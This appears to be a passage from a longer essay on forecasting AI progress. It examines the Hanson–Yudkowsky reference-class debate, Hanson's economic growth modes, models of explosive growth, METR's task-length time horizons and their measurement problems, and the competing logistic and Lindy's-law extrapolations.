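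### A record of unprecedented events

In October 2005, Hanson and Yudkowsky used a mailing list to discuss a paper on the outside view. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) claimed that no past situation was similar enough to AI for the method to work. He thought it needed data that were close to "independent and identically distributed", like repeated throws of the same die. Without such data, he argued, there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, and anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "screwed". His doubt didn't undermine a forecast of his own, because he didn't offer a date.

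Hanson answered by proposing a reference class of events that someone had predicted while saying that nothing else was similar to them. A researcher could collect these cases and count how many of the events happened and how long they took. The proposal is ingenious because insisting that AI has no precedent puts the prediction in this class.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson must have had a good idea of what the data would look like when he chose the class. He asked why Hanson didn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N, as Hanson's does. Nobody keeps a list of such cases, so the researcher would have to decide what counts, and would tend to remember successes or failures depending on the conclusion he wanted.

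Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that people can do statistics on any set of cases, and that leaving some out because of the conclusion they support also causes bias. He thought the inside view was so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement".

Suppose people have made 500 predictions of unprecedented events and five came true, a rate of 1%. A researcher who remembers every success but only one failure in five will find five successes among 104 cases, or about 5%. Yudkowsky is right that this estimate is badly biased, but it is still accurate enough for Hanson's argument, because it would be a useful warning to someone who was 90% sure of an unprecedented event and had no special evidence for it.

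### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson drew his own outside view from economic history. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) uses 54 data points to model two million years of world output as a series of exponential "modes". In each mode, a new way of producing things starts as a tiny part of the economy but grows much faster than the rest, until it dominates and the whole economy grows at its rate.

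In his simplest model, total output is the sum of the separate exponentials. He preferred a version that lets a transition be sudden or gradual:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode and y the new one. With a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and an a near zero makes it very slow. The best fit had a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and a = 0.094 for industry, which grew alongside farming and helped it.

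| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Doubling time, preferred model | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years | | about 16, of brain size |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | not needed | | |
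| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The last two columns use the preferred model. Hanson estimated the next mode by assuming that it would speed up growth as much as one of the earlier transitions had. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

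The precision comes from the choice of model. The plain sum fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but gives doubling times from about three weeks to four years. Hanson's own summaries also changed. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, told a mailing list to expect between one month and four years. He wrote of weeks in May 2000 and of days in a later version of the paper that December, adding that the data only "weakly" suggested this.

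One of the three speed-ups is a change from the growth of brains to the growth of an economy, so only two are changes from one economy to another. The record before 10,000 BC contains just two population estimates. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2010 post called the whole argument "just numerology" and complained that the earlier changes had little to do with one another.

Hanson's preferred model, which fitted two million years of history well, also has industry overtaking the older modes in 2020. At that point the old and new growth rates count equally, so output should double about every 12.5 years, which is growth of 5.7% a year. World output has grown by only roughly 3 to 4% a year since 2000, so the model overestimated growth over those twenty years.

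The estimated date of the next transition depends on whether one measures time in years or in doublings of output. Farming took over nearly 7,000 years ago, and only industry has replaced it in the roughly 140 half-centuries since, so a new mode in any given half-century looks very unlikely. But hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6, and industry had already passed 9 when Hanson wrote. By that count, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's reason for counting doublings was that a new mode may become possible only in an economy of a certain size, or that a larger economy may make more attempts to find one, but neither count can show whether this is correct.

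### Reference class tennis

When Hanson presented the growth modes on the blog Overcoming Bias in June 2008, he predicted that people would make excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, just as they had said that the old rules didn't apply to internet companies. Yudkowsky answered that an outside view can't be statistically reliable for new phenomena with different internal causes. He listed four differences between an AI-driven explosion and past economic growth, any one of which he thought would spoil the comparison:

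- AI that fully redesigns itself
- thought at the speed of transistors
- manufacturing at the scale of molecules
- minds that build other minds with chosen motives

He said he had the same objection to Kurzweil, who also extended trends across changes in the causes that seemed to produce them.

This argument is close to Popper's warning that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, but it works better against Kurzweil than against Hanson. Kurzweil needs his growth law to hold through each change of technology. Hanson expects the old growth rate to fail when the economy changes fundamentally, and he projects the size of the jump. Yudkowsky therefore has to explain why the next jump should be unlike earlier ones, and he tries to do so with his four differences.

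Hanson replied in the comments that societies had always improved their own means of improvement, in many ways at once. He saw no sharp boundary beyond which comparisons become useless. He also thought Yudkowsky underrated social science, where useful generalisations often cover cases with different inner workings. He was sceptical of theories of ever-accelerating change because economic data did not show any recent acceleration. He, too, trusted one historical pattern while doubting another. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their longer exchanges from the same year as these comments.

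In 2010 Yudkowsky used the name "reference class tennis" for arguments over which past events a new one should be compared with. A commenter known as taw had put the expected upheaval from AI in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", with an alleged success rate of 0%. Hanson put it in a class with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to go on as before look "pathetically overconservative". Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that their class was the right one. *Inside/Outside View* gives a milder example in which one person compares the internet with the invention of agriculture and another compares it with television. If both insist on the outside view, neither can say more than "I'm taking my reference class and going home!"

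Hanson has used more than one reference class. AI Impacts records his opinion that AI was probably at least a century away and that, from an outside view, the AI boom then under way looked no different from earlier ones. This is compatible with his growth modes, since something other than AI could start the next mode. But a reader who wanted an outside view of AI's arrival would get very different impressions from the growth modes and the earlier booms. The boom has since gone further than any before it, so earlier booms are now a less suitable reference class.

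Yudkowsky explained that the method works for students because each new essay is like another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He later turned this into a rule that if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and shouldn't call it an outside view. A forecaster who follows this rule can still take a line that has been straight for twenty years and extend it by another five.

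Yudkowsky's rule is sensible for narrow classes, but broad ones can pass it too easily. Hunting, farming and industry differ from one another so much that an economy run by AI might well fit among them. A class that broad should produce a wide range of forecasts, and Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is much too narrow. The rule would therefore be more useful if it also required wider forecasts from more varied classes.

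In a comment on the 2010 post, Hanson objected that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to stop the conversation, because he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to stop it, but thought he had done so in the 2008 post. To continue the discussion, Hanson wanted to compare the track records of the concepts each side used, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", while Yudkowsky wanted to list the past events without their labels and ask how much they implied about the new one.

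Hanson and Yudkowsky's sharpest exchange was about aliens. In a passage that Foresight Institute's *Alien invasion* reproduces, Hanson criticised people who want to broadcast messages into space on the theory that advanced aliens must be peaceful. He preferred to rely on the record of contact between cultures and species, which is discouraging. Yudkowsky asked, "Why extrapolate for AIs but not for aliens?" Hanson seemed to expect AIs to trade with people because contacts become more peaceful as technology improves, and Yudkowsky wanted to know why he didn't extend that trend to predict very peaceful aliens.

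This is a direct charge of special pleading. The history of contact is the same in both cases, but Hanson seems to use its average for aliens and its trend for AIs. He could reply that the cases differ in a relevant way, for example because AIs would develop inside human markets and legal systems, whereas aliens would arrive from outside, as conquerors often did. That may be a good defense, but it relies on reasoning about how AIs and aliens would behave, which is the inside view.

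### Steady growth or acceleration

Choosing a reference class can also mean choosing how far back to look. Output per person in the United States has grown by close to 2% a year for about 150 years, while the growth rate of world output has risen over thousands of years. These trends come from the same economic history but lead to very different forecasts. The table's doubling times for the world come from Hanson's simpler model. The gap between the first two rows is partly due to population growth, which is counted in total output but not in output per person.

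| Window | Doubling time | Growth over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| US output per person, about 1870 to now | 35 years | 2.7-fold |
| World output, 1903 to 2000 | 15 years | 10-fold |
| World output under farming, to 1730 | 860 years | 1.04-fold |
| World output over two million years, as a series of modes | weeks to years, once a new mode begins | depends on when it begins |

The case for the steady rate is strong by Strawson's ordinary standards. The rate lasted through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification, cars, computers and the internet. Several of these looked revolutionary at the time, yet none permanently moved growth far from 2%. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* supports constant percentage growth as a starting point and cites Moore's law as one example of an exponential that lasted. But it argues that we should expect "no less than exponential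 growth", which counts against stagnation without excluding faster growth.

Even the steady window doesn't make it nearly certain that the pattern will last through the coming century. If a forecaster knows only that the pattern has lasted 150 years, the default guess is that it will last about as long again. A common formula for this guess gives a probability of 150/(150 + *t*) that the pattern survives another *t* years, which is 86% for 25 years and 67% for 75 years. The formula doesn't predict whether growth would rise or fall if the pattern ended.

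A forecaster in 1730 could have extended thousands of years of growth under farming and predicted that world output would rise by about a quarter by 2000. By Hanson's figures, it rose more than 500-fold. Her method had worked for almost every earlier generation. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* separates two explanations. Growth may have accelerated continuously, or the Industrial Revolution may have begun a new mode. The last century of steady growth already departs from a pattern of continuous acceleration, but it is normal if growth comes in modes, in which case it gives no warning of the next jump.

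In 2021, Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, published by Coefficient Giving, made a detailed case for taking much faster growth seriously. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, or doubling in about 2.6 years. For most of history, more output could feed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop weakened around 1900 because richer families began to have fewer children. If AI could do the work of people, the economy could turn output directly into more workers by building machines, which would restore the loop.

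Davidson had another argument for readers who distrust such models. People don't fully understand why growth sped up over the long run or why it has been roughly constant since 1900. But they know it sped up a great deal, so they should give some probability to another speedup. This is a modest induction from the long-run record, because it doesn't go as far as forecasting that growth will speed up again.

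In an essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), David Roodman compares the present with earlier slowdowns, each of which ended in a burst of innovation such as the Enlightenment. He writes that this time may be different, "but it's impossible to be sure".

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that explosive growth depends on a "knife edge". In a simplified version of these models, machines (K) produce everything, and the economy invests a fixed share of output in more machines:

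dK/dt = s × K^α

This equation has the same form as the one for knowledge in Kurzweil's case, so growth is exponential if α is 1 and slower if α is below 1. If α is above 1, K becomes infinite in finite time, like the population in the 1960 calculation. Suppose growth starts at 30% a year and machines never wear out. After 20 years, K has grown 190-fold if α is 1, about 68-fold if α is 0.9, and about 1,700-fold if α is 1.1.

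So the long-run outcome depends on α, which nobody knows well. But with α at 0.9, the economy is still growing by about 19% a year after two decades. The objection refutes the claim that explosive growth would last forever. It is much weaker against the claim that growth could stay far above 2% for long enough to transform the world, unless α is well below 1 or something else, such as energy or land, becomes scarce first.

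### "AI is different"

By 2026 critics of arguments about AI risk had made the complaint more general. Whenever someone cites a precedent, such as earlier machines that created as many jobs as they destroyed, the reply is that AI is different. The critics object that no evidence could count against this reply, because it concerns a future system that its defenders can imagine to be as capable as their argument requires. They also point out that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and ask why anyone should trust a deduction about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

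Defenders answer that a known mechanism can justify setting a precedent aside. The histories of electricity and television are a good guide to how quickly businesses adopt a new technology, but a poor guide to whether AI could do all mental work, because nobody had a plausible account of how electricity or television could do it.

Nuclear weapons are a good example of a justified exception. Until 1945 every explosive released chemical energy, and anyone extrapolating from that record would have expected slightly better chemicals. But in 1939 physicists measured that a splitting uranium nucleus releases more than two neutrons on average, each of which can split another nucleus. This gave them good reason to expect a weapon outside the whole record. A chain reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split, and dies out if it causes fewer. Such a knife edge doesn't make a mechanism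 implausible, but the outcome depends on which side it falls on, which physicists could judge by measuring the neutrons. Nobody has a comparable measurement of α for an economy run by AI, so its mechanism is a reason to take explosive growth seriously but not to put a date on it.

A forecaster can combine evidence of a mechanism with the base rate from Hanson's reference class. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of predictions of unprecedented events come true, and that critics could confirm a working mechanism in advance for 60% of the true predictions and 10% of the false ones. Of 1,000 predictions, 125 would have a confirmed mechanism, and 30 of those would come true. A prediction with a confirmed mechanism would therefore have a 24% chance of coming true, which is almost five times the base rate but still below 50%.

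To justify an exception to a precedent, a forecaster has to identify the condition the precedent depended on and explain why AI would remove it. For the steady 2% growth, that condition could be that earlier inventions made workers more productive but couldn't make more workers. Defenders of this claim would have to give it up if AI systems did most paid work for ten years and growth stayed near 2%. The forecaster has to apply the same standard to precedents that support her forecast, because choosing exceptions only after seeing which way each precedent points is special pleading. If she dismisses a century of failed prophecies because AI is different, she can't then cite the Industrial Revolution as support for faster growth unless she can use the same mechanism to show why the first comparison fails and the second holds.

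Her exception may also apply to the trend she forecasts from. Suppose she uses the falling price of computing to predict when AI will take over research, and then says that research by AI will be unlike anything before. The past trend can support her forecast up to the takeover, but she needs another argument for what happens afterward, because human researchers produced the past rate of decline.

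## The length of tasks that AI systems complete

Many AI forecasts now start from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, rather than the price of computing. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper reported that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Someone who extends this trend but rejects earlier technologies as precedents because "AI is different" is open to the same criticism as Kurzweil.

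### How METR measures task length

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result of each one. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, someone estimates how long it would take. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success:

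p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human. METR picks the values of h and β that make the model's passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The number β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model should pass 75% of two-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. For it to pass 80% of tasks, they would have to be about 71 minutes long or shorter.

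The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work on its own. AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

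### Three doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks to re-estimate the length of tasks that 14 models complete. The table shows some of the results and METR's later figure for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
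| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | |

METR also gave three doubling times, which depend on where the fit starts. The last column below shows when the horizon would reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, if it grew from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon at each of these rates.

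| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | A month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | early 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

All three rows show exponential trends in the same quantity, so the advice to trust the exponential doesn't help us choose between them. This is Goodman's riddle again, with the starting year in place of the colour word. The longest window has the most data, but the measurements of its three earliest models come from METR's older set of tasks. The shortest window covers the latest methods of building AI, but it spans only two years.

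METR estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI systems complete had doubled every seven months over the whole record, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned a possible speed-up to every four months in 2024. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, the seven-month rate predicts about three hours by the release of Opus 4.6, and the four-month rate predicts about seven. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. As with the cost of solar panels, people who doubted that the past rate would continue were right, but progress was faster than that rate.

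The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a similar miss. Its author had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but the author raised the figure in case the recent speed-up was real. By February the horizon had already reached 12 hours, so the forecast allowed for only one more doubling in the remaining ten months. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with a doubling time of 89 days would have given about 120 hours for the end of the year.

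### At the edge of the task suite

METR's figures for the best models depend on details of its method. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve slightly too shallow. Because a strong model passes most of METR's tasks, a curve that is too shallow falls to 50% at too long a task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures above predate the correction, but the Opus 4.6 figure does not.

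A longer review by METR (2026), also from March, tried other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6.

| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has not published | 7.2 hours |
| Use only unpublished tasks and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours |

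In the second row, a better record on short tasks produces a shorter horizon because of how METR fits its curve. On that curve, a model this strong should pass almost every short task. When the model fails a few, the fitting procedure makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. If those failures become passes, the curve can be steeper and reach 50% at a shorter task length.

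The adjustment for errors is large because METR doesn't know the task lengths precisely. When it compared people's times on the same tasks, about 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of its best estimate, and guesses by experts and researchers were less accurate. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. Very high estimates are also more likely to be overestimates.

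According to METR, the errors in task length hardly affected the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Because they mainly raise the newest horizons, they make the trend look steeper than it is. If they had raised every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would not have changed, because a straight line on a logarithmic scale keeps its slope when it moves up or down. METR considers the choice of tasks an even bigger source of uncertainty. When it changed its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the AI models were mostly the same.

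On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The suite has almost no tasks longer than 20 hours, so the estimate for a model with a 20-hour horizon depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

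METR has since turned to harder tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five difficult tasks, including training a small language model quickly on a limited budget. On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

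Other people have estimated horizons beyond the range METR could measure in the spring. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates in a chart that the most powerful available models have horizons of 30 to 40 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Todd converted Anthropic's index of AI capability to task lengths. This assumes that the index and the horizon are still related as they were for earlier models, so Todd's figure is also an extrapolation.

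### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

A logistic curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential. If the present level is 1 and the ceiling is K, the logistic after n doublings of the exponential is at

K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−n))

The table works this out for a ceiling 100 times the present level.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic's growth rate, as a share of the original |
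|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 93% |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 76% |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 44% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 9% |

After three doublings, the exponential and logistic curves differ by 7%. A single measurement couldn't reveal that difference, because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the central value to more than twice it. After seven doublings, the exponential is 2.3 times as high as the logistic, and one measurement might just be enough to distinguish them. Seven doublings take about 20 months at the 89-day rate and almost four years at the 196-day rate.

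The record so far is even weaker evidence of how high the ceiling is. After three doublings, a logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 is at 7.9, and one with a ceiling of a million is even closer to the exponential's 8. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting logistic curves. It has seen no slowdown in the horizon, and when analysts fit a logistic to only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in the data can lead to very different ceilings. Wagenvoort also found that standard methods tend to put ceilings too low.

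A logistic curve's growth rate falls well before its level stops rising, so someone could have caught the failure of the 1960 population formula decades early. With a ceiling of 100, a doubling time of 89 days would lengthen to about 117 days after five doublings, while the level was still below a quarter of the ceiling. To detect such a slowdown, METR would have to measure the best models accurately, but those models are closest to the limit of what its task suite can measure.

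### The logistic fit of 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, was 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point. On the older task suite that they used, the leading models on either side of that date, OpenAI's o3 from April and xAI's Grok 4 from July, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The ceiling must therefore have been somewhere near 200 minutes.

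Ge and colleagues' logistic curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18. But they fitted their curve to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR minimized errors on a logarithmic scale. Measured in minutes, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts for more than predicting 20 minutes for a model with a 5-minute horizon. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the last few models, and the exponential growth of the first five years hardly affects it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them.

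Later models exceeded the ceiling. In December 2025, several weeks before the preprint, METR had put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the older suite, although the interval extended down to 110. Opus 4.6 followed within days of the preprint, at 12 hours on the new suite, which tends to give recent models longer horizons. Raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose on the new suite, puts it at about five hours. Only the most pessimistic analysis in the table for Opus 4.6 brings the model down to that level. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls the fit behind the ceiling the worst misidentified sigmoid of all.

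The same paper has a second model, which treats AI capability as the product of two logistic curves. One is for basic language models, with an inflection point in November 2024. The other is for "reasoning", the training that gets a model to work through a problem in steps, with an inflection point on 6 June 2026. This second model stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. It has not failed as badly as the single logistic, but the exponential it follows had already underestimated Opus 4.6.

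Under the second model, growth could also look exponential for years even though each technology behind it levels off. One component begins to rise before another reaches its ceiling, and because the components multiply, the total keeps growing. Kurzweil said much the same about successive paradigms, but he expected each new one to arrive in time to keep growth going. Ge and colleagues think progress will plateau without another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge whether to expect one.

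The failure of the single logistic doesn't refute the paper. Its stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make a rigorous forecast, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible. If two curves fit the record about equally well but lead to very different futures, the record doesn't justify confidence in either, even if one of them later fails.

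But a reader could easily think the paper claims more than that. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract states that the inflection point "has already passed". Those are claims about actual AI progress, and the later models are strong evidence against them. The IEA similarly defended its solar projections by calling them scenarios. Ge and colleagues have a better defence, because they included their qualification in the paper from the start and asked for stricter tests of AI forecasts, including their own.

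### The charge in both directions

Like Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, the slogan that all exponentials level off generalises from the past, in this case from curves such as those of epidemics and airspeed records. A sceptic who uses it to predict that AI will slow down is relying on how other curves ended, so he can't fault a forecaster merely for trusting past data when she extrapolates from the AI trend so far.

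The sceptic can reply that some limits follow from arithmetic rather than from past records. The 1960 population formula had to fail because no population can be infinite. But an AI that passed at least half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% time horizon without anything physical being infinite. To use this kind of argument, the sceptic has to find a limit on something the horizon depends on, such as electricity or money.

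The forecaster's argument has a similar weakness, because seven years of growth are evidence for an eighth only if whatever caused the growth continues, and a chart of task lengths doesn't show the causes. A forecaster who says she is only following the data leaves out this assumption.

The sceptic and the forecaster both doubt selectively, without contradicting themselves. But it would be special pleading for the sceptic to demand a mechanism for continued growth while offering none for the slowdown, or for the forecaster to demand one for the slowdown while offering none for continued growth.

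### How long should a seven-year trend last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's law to people who don't know the mechanism behind a process. Under this law, a process should last about as long again as it already has. He dates the AI trend from 2019, making it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within the next two years.

The derivation is short. Let T be the trend's present age and L its total lifetime. If we are looking at a random moment in that lifetime, the share that has already passed, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years if L is less than T + t, which means that more than T/(T + t) of its life has passed. The probability of that is

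t / (T + t)

With T = 7 and t = 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it ends within seven years is one half. Alexander writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean under this rule is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.

Alexander counts any change in the trend's shape as an end, so the 22% includes the chance of a speed-up, and the chance of a slowdown within two years is lower. The result also depends on what counts as the trend. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start, which lowers the chance to 18%. But judging by METR's figures, growth seems to have become faster around 2024. If so, the 89-day trend is only two to three years old, and under the rule, its chance of ending within two years is 40 to 50%. A forecaster who cites the seven-year record in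 support of the fast doubling time is combining evidence from two different trends.

The assumption of a random moment is harder to defend. Alexander motivates it with a geyser that, according to a sign, last erupted 100,000 years ago. It would be a strange coincidence if the geyser erupted within an hour of a passer-by reading the sign, because the passer-by arrived for unrelated reasons. But people write essays about AI trends because those trends have become dramatic, and an exponential is most dramatic late in its life. Suppose people argue about a trend only in the second half of its lifetime, and we are at a random moment within that half. The chance that a trend that has lasted seven years ends within the next two is then 44%, twice Alexander's figure. If people argued about trends only in the first half, the chance would be zero, since the trend would have at least seven years left.

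The rule can also give contradictory estimates when two trends are connected. It gives the AI trend a 50% chance of lasting another seven years. At a doubling every 196 days, the horizon would then be about 8,000 times as long as that of Opus 4.6, or around 50 years of full-time work. American output per person has grown steadily for about 150 years, so the rule gives that trend only a 4% chance of breaking within seven years. But AI systems that could complete half of all 50-year projects would probably break it, in which case the two estimates can't both be right. Someone who treats both trends as black boxes can't choose between the estimates. Choosing requires some knowledge of how AI affects the economy, and the rule is meant for people who have no such knowledge.

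### What keeps the trend going

The obvious candidates are computing power, data, money and new ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined some of these inside one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved on the company's capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build the models, was not the reason. It attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI.

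That is the feedback loop Kurzweil described, and would give a forecaster reason to expect growth at least as fast as before. METR also saw no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion, and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during its investigation. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its view.

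Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano for a different explanation. They find that much of the acceleration comes from faster growth in spending and other inputs. Which explanation is right may hardly matter for the next year, but it matters a great deal after that. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the best model costs $1 billion to train and that progress requires this cost to triple every year. The cost would be $9 billion after two years, which a large company could pay, and almost $2.2 trillion after seven. The trend could then last two more years, but probably not the seven that Lindy's law gives as the median, unless better methods replaced most of the spending.

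Some drivers can also speed up a trend only once. Newsroom America attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded when its attempts succeed. If developers raise the share of their computing power spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%, the amount spent on it grows 50-fold even if the total stays the same. They can't repeat that increase, so afterwards the amount can grow only about as fast as the total. Part of the fast trend since 2024 may come from a shift of this kind.

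People can also end a trend on purpose, as families did when they chose to have fewer children. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all leading AI companies to slow down together, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. We can't tell which side will prevail by fitting a curve to past task lengths.

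### Whether human hours are the right quantity

Even a perfect forecast of METR's horizon might not show what AI systems can do in most real work. METR says its contractors know little about a task when they start, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, but the horizons were very different, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

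Naam compared the benchmark with records of research work inside two AI companies. By his estimate, AI models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 80% horizons he derives from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. A constant gap of this size would only push back the forecast dates. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or 15 months at the 89-day rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the horizon for real work is increasing much more slowly than the benchmark horizon.

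In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded at research tasks of different lengths. As a rough check, the last two rows of the table apply METR's curve to these success rates, using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
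| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon rises 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's trends. The 80% horizon barely moves, although both horizons are calculated from the same four percentages. Success improved a lot on long tasks, which flattened the curve, and a flatter curve can fall to 50% at a much longer task length while falling to 80% at almost the same length as before. These numbers are very rough because two points determine each curve and the 80% horizons lie far below the task lengths in the data. METR, with many more tasks, finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% on its benchmark. But the calculation shows how Naam and the forecasters he criticises could both be reading their charts correctly.

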